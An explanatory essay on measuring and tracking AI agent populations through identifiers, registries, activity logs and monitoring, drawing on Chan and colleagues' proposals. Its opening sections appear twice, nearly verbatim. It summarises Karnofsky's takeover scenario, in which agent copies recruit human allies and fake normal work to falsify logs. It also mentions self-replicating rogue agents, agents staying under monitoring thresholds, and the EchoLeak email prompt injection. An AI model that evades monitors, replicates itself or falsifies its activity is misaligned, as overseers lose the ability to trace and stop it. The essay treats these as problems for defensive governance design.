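# Identifiers, registration and activity logs for AI agents as a way to track agent populations

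## What overseers need to know about agent populations

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. Most current agents consist of a language model, a set of tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and a program that calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers' questions and search the web, and some people run their own at home. Many agents run at the same time, some start other agents, and no company or government has a full count of them.

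Overseers are the people whose job is to watch agents, such as a company's safety team, a regulator, an auditor or someone investigating an incident. They need visibility, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Deployers and compute providers hold much of this information, and some companies are both. Deployers run agents for users or for internal use, so they have access to all of the agents' inputs and outputs. Compute providers supply the hardware and know how much computing each customer buys, but they generally know much less about what it is used for.

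### One request, six instances

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday, and the agent starts five sub-agents to look into flights, hotels, car hire, visa rules and the weather. The user sees a single chat window, but there are six instances. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and history.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial product that works this way. A lead agent writes a plan, starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, waits for their results and decides whether it needs more. Another agent then adds the citations. The number of sub-agents varies with the question. Anthropic's instructions to the lead agent suggest one for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research, and early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple query. OpenAI offers developers a similar feature, in which a main agent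 can create, message, wait for and interrupt its sub-agents.

How many agents planned the holiday depends on the unit.

| Unit | Total for the holiday request |
|---|---|
| Products | 1 |
| User accounts | 1 |
| Models | 2, if the lead agent uses a larger model than the sub-agents |
| Credentials (keys with which software proves its right to use a service) | 1 if the instances share a key, 6 if each has its own |
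| Instances | 6 |
| Tool calls | 50 to 75, if each sub-agent makes 10 to 15 |

The number of agents also depends on whether we count all those started over a period or only those running at one moment. If a million users make the same request in one day, the deployer starts six million instances. If each instance runs for five minutes, the average number running at any moment is 6,000,000 × 5 / 1,440, or about 21,000. Both figures are correct answers to "how many agents are there?", but they differ by a factor of almost 300. Forecasts have the same ambiguity. In Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026), the investor Rohit Krishnan predicted that serious use of agents would soon lead to a trillion of them. If eight billion people each made 21 holiday requests, those requests would start about a trillion instances. If the requests were spread evenly over a year, fewer than ten million instances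 would be running at once.

Published figures mostly count products, tools or tool calls rather than agent instances. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and noted how little public data exists on where and how organisations deploy agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Anthropic could not reliably group those calls into sessions, because each reached its servers as a separate request, but it could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A sample of tool calls also over-represents agents that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do.

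Open-source agents further complicate the count. According to Axios, OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own computer and calls on larger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. If one OpenClaw agent uses all three, each model company has a record of only part of its activity, and adding up their customer records could count the agent three times.

### The questions an overseer asks

What to count therefore depends on what the overseer wants to do with the count. Someone who wants to stop a misbehaving agent needs to know how many instances are running now and which ones started which, since stopping the lead agent may leave its sub-agents running. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A deployer whose own software starts the sub-agents can at least record each one, but the problem remains when an agent opens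 an account with another company and starts sub-agents there.

Overseers also need to know who runs the instances, because somebody has to receive complaints and shutdown orders. They need to know how the agents interact too, because one agent's log would reveal little about problems that arise between agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of price-fixing, where each agent's prices may look ordinary and only the correlation between them raises suspicion. They also point to the 2010 "flash crash", in which feedback between automated trading programs drove a sudden market fall.

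Finally, overseers need to know which agents are missing from the records. A registry contains only the agents that someone entered, so the overseer has to compare it with data the registrants did not enter, such as the compute provider's usage figures or the traffic on a company's network.

### Why a population needs signals of its own

Much AI oversight focuses on individual models. Regulators and companies measure the computing power used to train a model, and testers probe what it can do. These methods can miss changes that come from running more copies of a model and connecting them.

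Holden Karnofsky makes the extreme version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes an AI system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. He estimates that the computing power used to train the system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to some 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. If they coordinated against people, he argues, they could gain decisive power even if none were more intelligent than a human. He leaves the question of why they would do so to other essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also estimates that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each able to work independently.

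Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the agents by switching off servers, because the agents might persuade human allies to rent servers for them, or stay on a company's machines while faking normal work. Both tactics would make the records misleading, since the registered owner would be a person with no apparent link to the agents in the first case, and the activity logs would be false in the second.

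Another objection to the premise about running costs is that reasoning models use a lot of computing for each answer. OpenAI's o3 cost around $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting, and nobody runs hundreds of millions of copies at that price. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would bring a $3,000 task down to about $12 in four years. They add that more advanced models may need much more computing, so the cost of running the newest ones may not fall as fast. I expect high running costs to delay large populations of any given model more than prevent them.

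## What overseers need to know about agent populations

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. Most current agents consist of a language model, tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and a program that calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers' questions and search the web, and some people run their own at home. Many agents run at the same time, some start other agents, and no company or government has a full count of them.

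Overseers are the people who monitor agents: a company's safety team, a regulator, an auditor or an incident investigator. They need visibility, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. Deployers and compute providers hold much of this information. A deployer runs an agent and offers it to users or uses it internally, so the deployer has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs. A compute provider supplies the hardware and knows how much computing a customer buys, but generally knows much less about what the customer uses it for. Some companies are both.

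### One request, six instances

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday. The agent starts five sub-agents to look into flights, hotels, car hire, visa rules and the weather. The user sees a single chat window, but there are six instances, including the original agent, each a running copy of an agent with its own task and history.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial product in which a lead agent writes a plan, starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, waits for their results and decides whether it needs more. Another agent then adds the citations. The number of sub-agents varies with the question. Anthropic advises the lead agent to use one for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research, though early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple query. OpenAI offers developers a similar feature, in which a main agent can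 create, message, wait for and interrupt its sub-agents.

How many agents planned the holiday depends on the unit.

| Unit | Total for the holiday request |
|---|---|
| Products | 1 |
| User accounts | 1 |
| Models | 2, if the lead agent uses a larger model than the sub-agents |
| Credentials (keys with which software proves its right to use a service) | 1 if the instances share a key, 6 if each has its own |
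| Instances | 6 |
| Tool calls | 50 to 75, if each sub-agent makes 10 to 15 |

The number of agents also depends on whether one counts all the instances started over a period or only those running at once. If a million users make the same request in one day, the deployer starts six million instances. If each instance runs for five minutes, the average number running at once is 6,000,000 × 5 / 1,440, or about 21,000. Both figures correctly answer "how many agents are there?", but the first is almost 300 times the second. Forecasts have the same ambiguity. In Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026), the investor Rohit Krishnan predicted that meaningful use of agents would quickly lead to a trillion of them. Eight billion people who each made 21 holiday requests would start a trillion instances, but if the requests were spread over a year, fewer than ten million would be running at once.

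Most published figures count something other than agent instances. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, analysed 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and noted that little public data exists on the deployment of the agents themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Anthropic could not reliably group those calls into sessions, because each reached its servers as a separate request, but it could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A sample of tool calls also over-represents agents that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do.

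Open-source agents complicate the count further. According to Axios, OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own computer and calls on larger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. If one OpenClaw agent uses all three, each model company receives only part of its activity, and adding up the companies' records could count the agent three times.

### The questions an overseer asks

The right way to count agents depends on what the overseer wants to do with the count. To stop a misbehaving agent, an overseer needs to know how many instances are running and which instance started which, because stopping the lead agent may leave its sub-agents running. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking. A deployer whose own software starts the sub-agents can record each one, but the difficulty remains when an agent starts sub-agents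 through another company's service.

The overseer also needs to know who runs the instances, because somebody has to receive the complaint or the order to shut down. The overseer needs to know how the agents interact, too. Chan and colleagues give the example of price-fixing, where each agent's prices may look ordinary and only the correlation between them raises suspicion. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop. An overseer would learn little about either problem from one trader's order log.

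Overseers also need to know which agents are missing from the records. A registry contains only the agents that someone entered, so an overseer has to compare it with data the registrants did not supply, such as a compute provider's usage figures or the traffic on a company's network.

### Why a population needs signals of its own

Much AI oversight is done one model at a time. Regulators and companies measure the computing power used to train a model, and testers probe what it can do. These methods can miss changes that come from running more copies of a model and connecting them.

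Holden Karnofsky sets out the extreme version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. He estimates that the computing power used to train the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. If they coordinated against people, he argues, they could win without being much more intelligent than humans. He leaves the question of why they would do so to other essays. Amodei makes a related estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each able to act independently.

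Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the agents, because they could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or stay on a company's machines while faking normal work. Both would make an overseer's records unreliable. In the first case, the registered owner of the servers would be a person with no visible link to the agents, and in the second, the activity logs would be false.

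Another objection is that running costs will limit the number of agents. Reasoning models use a lot of computing for each answer, and OpenAI's o3 in an expensive setting cost around $3,000 per task. At that price, hundreds of millions of copies would be unaffordable. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would bring a $3,000 task down to about $12 in four years. They add that more advanced models may need much more computing. High running costs probably delay large populations of any given model more than they rule them out.

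It is less certain that many copies of one model gain much from working together, and Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open research question. Anthropic's research product offers some evidence that they can. A larger model leading a team of smaller ones scored 90.2% higher on an internal research test than the larger model working alone. The team needed no new training run, but it used far more computing, processing about 15 times as many tokens (units of text) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also found such teams less suited to most coding tasks, which are harder to split up.

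In dominance through self-improvement, by contrast, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Each round typically ends in a new or altered model, so measures of training compute and tests of that model are directly relevant to the danger. These measures are still imperfect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a fixed compute threshold lets through increasingly capable models. In the coordination case, there may be no new model to measure, but running a large population of agents still takes hardware, and a compute provider may notice the demand. The two routes can also combine if a large group of agents works on AI research.

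*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes monitoring the agent population as a whole for three signals: groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, clusters of agents with stable and unusually dense communication, and a jump in the rate at which agents create new agents. Agents may learn to keep their activity just below a fixed threshold, so the proposal includes hidden triggers that change over time. Its main limit is that it assumes a controlled market that agents can enter only after registration, and most agents on the open internet are under no such constraint.

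There is still disagreement about how likely any of this is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes some loss-of-control scenarios that involve a single system and others that involve many. It describes recent experiments as evidence about component capabilities, but does not conclude that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

### Identifiers, registries, logs and monitoring

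Four tools with different functions recur in proposals for tracking agents. An agent identifier is a string or credential that shows that an agent is acting and, if it is specific enough, which instance. In the holiday example, the hotel sub-agent could attach an identifier to its booking request. The identifier could include an ancestor link, which records the instance that created the sub-agent, so that the hotel or an investigator could trace the booking back to the lead agent.

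A registry is a list of agents, their owners and their status. A company, a standards project or a state can keep one. Registries suit long-running agents, such as a bank's customer service agent, better than sub-agents that finish within minutes.

An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, to be read afterwards. Real-time monitoring checks activity while it happens and need not store anything. Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a messaging service, which can filter out a harmful message at once without keeping the chat. For the holiday agent, a monitor could pause any payment above €2,000, while a log would help explain a week later why the agent booked the wrong dates.

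### Four groups of agents

These tools reach some agents and miss others. From the point of view of a particular overseer, agents fall into four groups:

- Recorded and watched. The deployer knows that the agent exists, keeps track of what it does, and has people or software checking it.
- Recorded but unwatched. The agent has an entry in the inventory and perhaps a full log, but nobody reads the log and no monitor is running.
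- Unrecorded through neglect. An employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop without telling the IT department, or a team forgets a test agent that is still running.
- Unrecorded because someone, or the agent, avoids records. A criminal may run a downloadable model on private hardware for this reason. The group also includes rogue deployments, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and self-replicating agents that set up working copies of themselves on other machines.

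The same agent can belong to different groups for different overseers. The employee's OpenClaw agent is missing from the employer's inventory, but the company whose model it calls may log and monitor every request.

The remedies also differ. Someone has to start reading the logs of agents that are recorded but unwatched, and an easy registration process may bring in those left unregistered through neglect. Neither does much about deliberate evasion. For that, overseers need evidence that the evader does not control. In a summary of *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan similarly says that some people who run agents themselves will skip the precautions, and that self-monitoring does not prevent intentional misuse.

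### Coverage, detection delay and attribution

Coverage is the share of all running agents that a measure can reveal:

coverage = agents the measure reveals / all agents running

Overseers usually don't know how many agents are running, so they can't calculate what share is registered. A bank that knows it runs 1,000 agents and has registered 950 can report 95% coverage, but nobody can give an equivalent figure for the internet. A high percentage can also mislead, because 99% coverage of a million agents still leaves 10,000 unregistered, and these may include most of the agents whose operators want to hide.

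Detection delay is the time from an agent's first unwanted action until an overseer notices it. Real-time monitoring can cut it to seconds when the action breaks a clear rule. Harm that appears only in aggregate, such as bias in a hiring agent's decisions, may take months to notice. But agents often work quickly. Anthropic found that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and for around 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. A team that reads its logs once a day will nearly always notice an unwanted action after the agent has stopped.

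Attribution means establishing which instance acted and which person or organisation answers for it. An overseer may be able to establish only one of these. If one of the holiday sub-agents books a non-refundable room by mistake, the payment card leads to the user but does not show which of the six instances made the error. With an instance identifier but no verified owner, the overseer can tell which instance acted but not who is responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent's identifier, and those of any agents it creates, tied to the owner's legal identity.

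A long detection delay can also make attribution impossible. Chan and colleagues cite a Google service for customers who did not want their data logged, which kept records for 72 hours. An investigator who learned of an incident on the fourth day would find that its records had been deleted.

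## The 2024 proposals for agent identifiers and activity logs

Two papers from 2024 give fairly detailed designs for these tools. *Visibility into AI Agents* compares identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the identifier further. Both papers focus on agents that a deployer runs for users, because the deployer can attach an identifier to the agent's outputs and keep the log. At the time, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, since the most capable models were available only through them.

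### Three choices for an identifier

A deployer that wants to label its agents has to decide which of their outputs carry the identifier. A request to another company's software can include it as a line of text in the header, while an image needs a watermark, which a determined user may be able to remove. The deployer could also label only outputs with larger consequences, such as purchases or requests for computing power above some threshold. For the holiday agent, that would mean labelling the hotel booking but not the weather searches.

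The deployer also has to decide who can see the identifier. When an agent pays for a hotel room, the identifier might be useful to the hotel, the bank and the company that runs the payment software. Chan and colleagues add that other agents may also need to see it for anyone to identify problems that arise between agents.

Identifiers vary in how specific they are. The least specific kind shows only that some agent is acting, which is enough to comply with a law that requires bots to disclose themselves. A more specific identifier points to a single instance, which is more useful to an investigator but takes more work. Anyone can copy an identifier, so the deployer may need cryptography to prove that it belongs to its agent.

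### Agent cards

Chan and colleagues use the term agent card for the extra information a deployer attaches to an identifier. For the hotel sub-agent, the card could include the underlying model's test results and previous incidents. It could also record that another agent created this instance, what its goal is, which tools and permissions it has, and whether it has a fixed lifetime. Other entries would name the user, the compute provider, the developers and any other people the agent has dealt with.

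Suppose a regulator receives reports that an agent is running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the matching card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. A longer card is more helpful, but it takes more work to compile and reveals more about the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of detail should rise with the risk of the activity. Some entries would also be hard to keep accurate. The card is supposed to include both the goal the user gave the agent and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing, and the second may change while the agent runs.

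### Monitoring several agents at once

To catch problems such as price-fixing, Chan and colleagues propose that monitors use identifiers to track which agents have interacted, and issue an alert when a measure of their joint activity, such as the correlation between their prices, passes a threshold. The same approach could reveal many agents moving money or data at the same time, which could crash a server or a market.

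A monitor could also flag a single agent that is gaining unusual influence because it makes very large transactions, uses a lot of computing power or runs many sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the activity until the user approves it, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. The sub-agent flag is probably the most useful for tracking population growth, since a deployer could notice within seconds that one agent was starting hundreds of others.

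However, each deployer can monitor only its own agents. If four sellers fix prices with agents from four deployers, no deployer has all the prices. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan later proposed that companies pool anonymised data on agent behaviour to look for signs of large-scale failure. Chan compares this to the work of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the United States created after the 2008 financial crisis. Chan also warns that competition concerns may lead AI companies to share less than they should.

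### What the logs should record, and for how long

A log can include the user's instructions, the results that tools return, the agent's reasoning, its use of memory and its actions. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how long the agent has been running and how much computing it has used, since an overseer might want to limit the lifetime of some agents. Companies whose tools an agent uses can also keep logs. The hotel's log would record which room the holiday agent booked, and the deployer's log might record why the agent chose it.

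The 2024 paper gives no fixed retention period. It notes that harm may appear long after an agent has stopped, and that a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory and instructions, in which case investigators need both logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that deployers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, along with timestamps, location data and anonymised user and session identifiers. Deployers would keep these records for a default period, and for longer if an investigation required it or the agent worked in a riskier setting, such as financial decision-making.

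Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days would be long enough to investigate a scam that victims report within a week, but too short for a hiring agent whose bias takes months to notice, unless the deployer had decided in advance that hiring was risky enough to keep the data longer. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict eligibility rules to reduce misuse.

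EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the value of logs. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but don't explain why Copilot complied. To find out why, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs.

### What counts as one instance

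An identifier for a single instance requires a rule about where one instance ends and another begins. In *IDs for AI Systems*, an instance corresponds to a user and a history of interaction. Two users' ChatGPT sessions are therefore separate instances, even if they use the same model. The sessions are treated separately because they can behave differently. If an attacker hijacks one through a hidden instruction on a web page, the other continues as before, unless the two exchange messages or share something such as a bank account.

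Existing records rarely distinguish between instances. An API key (a password that software uses to reach a service) usually identifies a user or device, and only at one service. A user account separates one user's activity from another's but combines all of a user's sessions. A system card, a developer's description of a model and its test results, covers every copy of the model.

The proposed ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and a set of attributes. An attribute is any information that could be relevant to the instance, and the ID can either include it or link to it. For a basic version, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest a system card, a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

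The identifier has the format `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The holiday planner might be `travel-3:5001` and its hotel sub-agent `travel-3:5002`. If the deployer switched the product to a different underlying model, the system identifier would change as well. The paper also covers several cases where it is less clear whether an agent needs a new ID.

| Event | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
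| A user opens a new chat | New instance identifier |
| A user reloads a saved chat | Keep the old ID, since past incidents and context still matter |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions (a branch) | A separate ID for each branch, with links to the ancestor |
| Several instances combine into a new one (a composite) | New ID for the composite, with links to its parts, which keep their own IDs |
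| A user fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data) | New system identifier, with a link to the original system |

These rules affect any count of agents. A chat that someone reloads every day for a year is one instance, but regenerating an answer and continuing both versions produces at least two. Deployers will also miss some new instances. If a user writes a program that combines the answers of two chatbots, each deployer records only an ordinary session, not the combined agent.

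### Forged and stolen identifiers

When the hotel receives a booking with an ID, it needs a way to check that the ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks and suggest existing technology to counter each.

An attacker could tamper with the ID on its way to the hotel, for instance by deleting the record of a past incident. TLS, the encryption protocol that protects most web traffic, already prevents this for agents that communicate over the internet.

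In ID spoofing, an attacker writes a new ID and claims that a well-known deployer issued it. To guard against this, the deployer digitally signs each ID with a secret key, and the hotel checks the signature with the matching public key. A trusted third party can confirm that the public key belongs to the deployer.

In instance spoofing, an attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Signing only the ID does not prevent this, because the deployer's signature is still valid. The deployer has to bind the ID to the particular message its agent sent, so that the hotel can tell if someone has moved the ID to another message. C2PA, a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from, uses this kind of binding.

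All of these remedies concern the ID's origin, but an ID with a valid signature can still contain false or outdated information. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. Regular audits could catch such errors, but auditors can fail too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. The paper cites evidence from Benjamin Edelman that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

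### Tracing a scam call

*IDs for AI Systems* includes a scenario in which a user uses an agent to make scam phone calls. Suppose the agent starts three sub-agents, two with its own deployer, company A, and one with company B.

| Instance | Deployer | Identifier | Ancestor link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | A | `A-model:100` | None |
| Sub-agent 1 | A | `A-model:101` | `A-model:100` |
| Sub-agent 2 | A | `A-model:102` | `A-model:100` |
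| Sub-agent 3 | B | `B-model:877` | `A-model:100` |

Each sub-agent must give its ID to a telephone company, which stores the ID with the record of the call. A victim of sub-agent 3 complains, and the telephone company passes the record to the police. The ID leads them to deployer B, and the ID's ancestor link leads them to the parent at deployer A. The police get a warrant for A's logs, which connect the parent to a user account. Because the parent's ID also lists its descendants, A can shut down sub-agents 1 and 2 even though nobody has complained about them.

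The step from B to A is the most fragile. Deployer B receives only a request to start an agent. It can fill in the ancestor link if the parent sent its own ID with the request. Otherwise, B has only the details of the account that made the request.

The trail also breaks if the user runs sub-agent 2 at home with a downloadable model. No deployer then issues an ID, and the user can leave it out or invent one. A victim of sub-agent 2 can give the police a phone number, and the telephone company may have an IP address. If someone else reports sub-agent 3, the police may still find the user, but sub-agent 2 may be missing from the parent's list of descendants and could continue calling after A and B have shut down the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect agents without an ID, but this would work only if the company could tell an agent from a human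 customer.

Copying inputs by hand is harder to notice. Suppose the user pastes the parent's instructions into a new session at deployer B instead of letting the parent start sub-agent 3. B issues a valid ID with no ancestor link. The ID leads to an account at B, and if the user opened that account under a false name, it may be impossible to trace the agent further. A deployer could search for similar inputs across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only in high-stakes domains. It would not help here, because the original instructions are in A's records.

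The benefit may be modest even with every link in place, because the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that the police could investigate without IDs, but that IDs would save them time.

IDs may shorten detection delay more when an agent misbehaves in several places at once. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent that recommends media and shopping malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can revoke the agent's API key, but the agent can move to another forum. If the forums all report the same ID, the deployer can see that a single instance is behind the complaints and shut it down.

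### What an overseer could total

In a summary of *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan suggests that aggregated identifiers could help measure the overall level of agent activity in different domains. What can be counted depends on what the identifiers record. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 payment requests from agents in a day. If the identifiers record only that some agent is acting, the bank can count the requests but not the agents. If they point to instances, it might find that 4,000 instances made the requests. With ancestor links, it might trace those instances back to 1,500 agents that users started themselves. Monthly counts would show whether agents were creating more sub-agents than before, one of the signals Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to watch. Agent cards would also allow totals by sector and by deployer.

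Deployers could count the identifiers they issue. This count would include instances that never contact a bank, but it would show how many were started, and an overseer would need start and stop times to work out how many were running at once. Adding totals from different services could count one agent several times, as with OpenClaw, unless someone compared the lists and removed duplicates.

These totals would leave out agents without identifiers. If every bank required an identifier, the totals could include most agents that make payments, though not those that pass as human customers. The share of other agents included would still be unknown.

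### Why anyone would adopt identifiers

Users gain little directly from identifying their agents, so the proposals rely mostly on pressure from other parties. A service could limit the number of requests from agents without an ID and let agents with one skip CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep software out. Deployers would then have a commercial reason to issue IDs, because their agents would work better with them. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, as they already require identity checks on people for some such transactions.

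Chan and colleagues compare this with HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. HTTPS gradually became normal without a central authority enforcing it, as browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked it. The non-profit Let's Encrypt helped by issuing the necessary certificates free and automatically. A similar service could issue IDs to people who run their own agents.

Unlike a website, which cannot easily hide from a browser that it has no valid certificate, an agent may be able to avoid presenting an ID by using the same web pages as a person. In 2024, agents had difficulty with those pages, so interfaces designed for software were attractive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from other traffic and could offer them faster or more reliable access. Chan and colleagues warned that there might be little time to encourage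 their use, since agents might soon manage well enough without them.

Companies also have less incentive to measure agent populations than to identify individual agents. Chan expects them to build most of the infrastructure that helps users control agents and helps agents deal with websites, because it makes their products more valuable. Customers are less likely to choose an agent for its effect on systemic risk, and no single company profits much from a count of all agents. Chan suggests that governments could have statistics agencies gather data on agent adoption by sector.

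### Limits and the case for small experiments

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experimentation with IDs. They would start with settings where agents can have a large impact, such as financial transactions and contact with people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses that explain this caution. A thief could use a stolen ID to send spam, and the ID's owner might lack the expertise to prove their innocence, so an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Users could lend their IDs, or use an agent with an ID to buy something for an agent without one, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. Businesses might also ignore IDs or misunderstand the test results in them. *Visibility into AI Agents* likewise does not advocate immediate implementation.

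### Privacy and concentration of power

Chan and colleagues themselves raise the objection that if agents do most of a person's errands, information about the agents is nearly information about the person. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a few deployers. A government could force a deployer to reveal who is behind an identifier, and companies could use the records to rank customers and unfairly refuse some of them.

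Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, raised similar concerns after a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) contrasts two records of the same trip: a list of the airline websites a person visited, and an instruction to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition and allows the person to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan is particularly worried that identifiers could let services connect a person's activities in different contexts, much as online tracking does now. A service can check that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave the permission, so some purposes people cite for identification may not require it.

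One reply is selective disclosure, in which each party receives only the attributes it needs. For example, the authorities might be able to obtain the user's name while the hotel cannot. A deployer could also check a private system prompt for a jailbreak (instructions designed to defeat the model's safeguards) and tell the hotel only whether it contains one. This reduces what each party learns at first, but Chan and colleagues admit that stopping a recipient from passing information on is difficult.

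Even with selective disclosure, two services that receive no attributes can still match their records using the agent's identifier. A deployer could prevent this by giving the agent a different identifier for each service, but then the forums in the earlier scenario could not tell that the same agent was spamming all of them, and only the deployer could remove duplicates from a count. Flanagan's objection therefore applies most strongly to using the same identifier across services, which is what makes identifiers useful for tracking populations.

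Aggregation works better when the overseer only wants totals. Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so they reveal very little about any one person. An overseer could publish the number of agents making payments each month without releasing any individual's records, although someone would still have to store and protect those records. Aggregation does not help an investigator find a particular user.

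Chan and colleagues propose that investigators' access should depend on risk and need. An investigator might have to show a compelling reason, or get approval from an independent adjudicator, before seeing records that identify a user. They cite the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, which collects personal information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold. The drawback is that overseers would know least about agents in low-risk settings, where harm might arise only from the combined effect of many agents.

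The objection about concentration of power concerns who gets to run agents. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved deployers, users would feel pressure to choose those deployers, even if they logged too much or their agents worked badly in the user's language. Oversight by compute providers raises a similar concern, since a handful of companies dominate the compute market. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, open-source tools that let anyone add an identifier, and requirements limited to high-risk services. Another option is for courts to consider compliance when deciding liability, instead of having services refuse agents without identifiers. These measures would leave users more freedom, but Chan and colleagues concede that voluntary standards might reveal little about malicious use.

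### How the proposals changed after 2024

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* divides the functions of the 2024 ID among separate tools. Identity binding connects an agent to a legally recognised person or company. Certification checks claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. The agent ID holds this information and presents it to others. This division helps protect privacy because an agent could show that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who that is. Identity binding also addresses a gap in the scam-call example, where the ancestor links lead to an account but do not establish who opened it. *IDs for AI Systems* had treated the user's identity as an optional attribute.

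The later paper discusses in more detail what happens if few organisations take part. An ID is useful only if others recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes can help the first company that installs it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations with few resources might begin with tools that don't depend on wide adoption. They also warn that rival ID systems may not accept each other's IDs, and that an insecure system could be hard to replace once it was widespread. Their precedent is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks without verifying the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the protocol.

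The 2025 paper adds a security risk. Attackers who obtained records of agents' activity could work out which agents were worth attacking and which services they often used, then plant malicious instructions on those services. *IDs for AI Systems* had warned that advertisers and political groups might try to influence agents they could recognise, but it paid less attention to the theft of records.

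Other researchers have developed the ID into credentials that extend existing login systems. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), one token describes the agent, and the user signs another that authorises it to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

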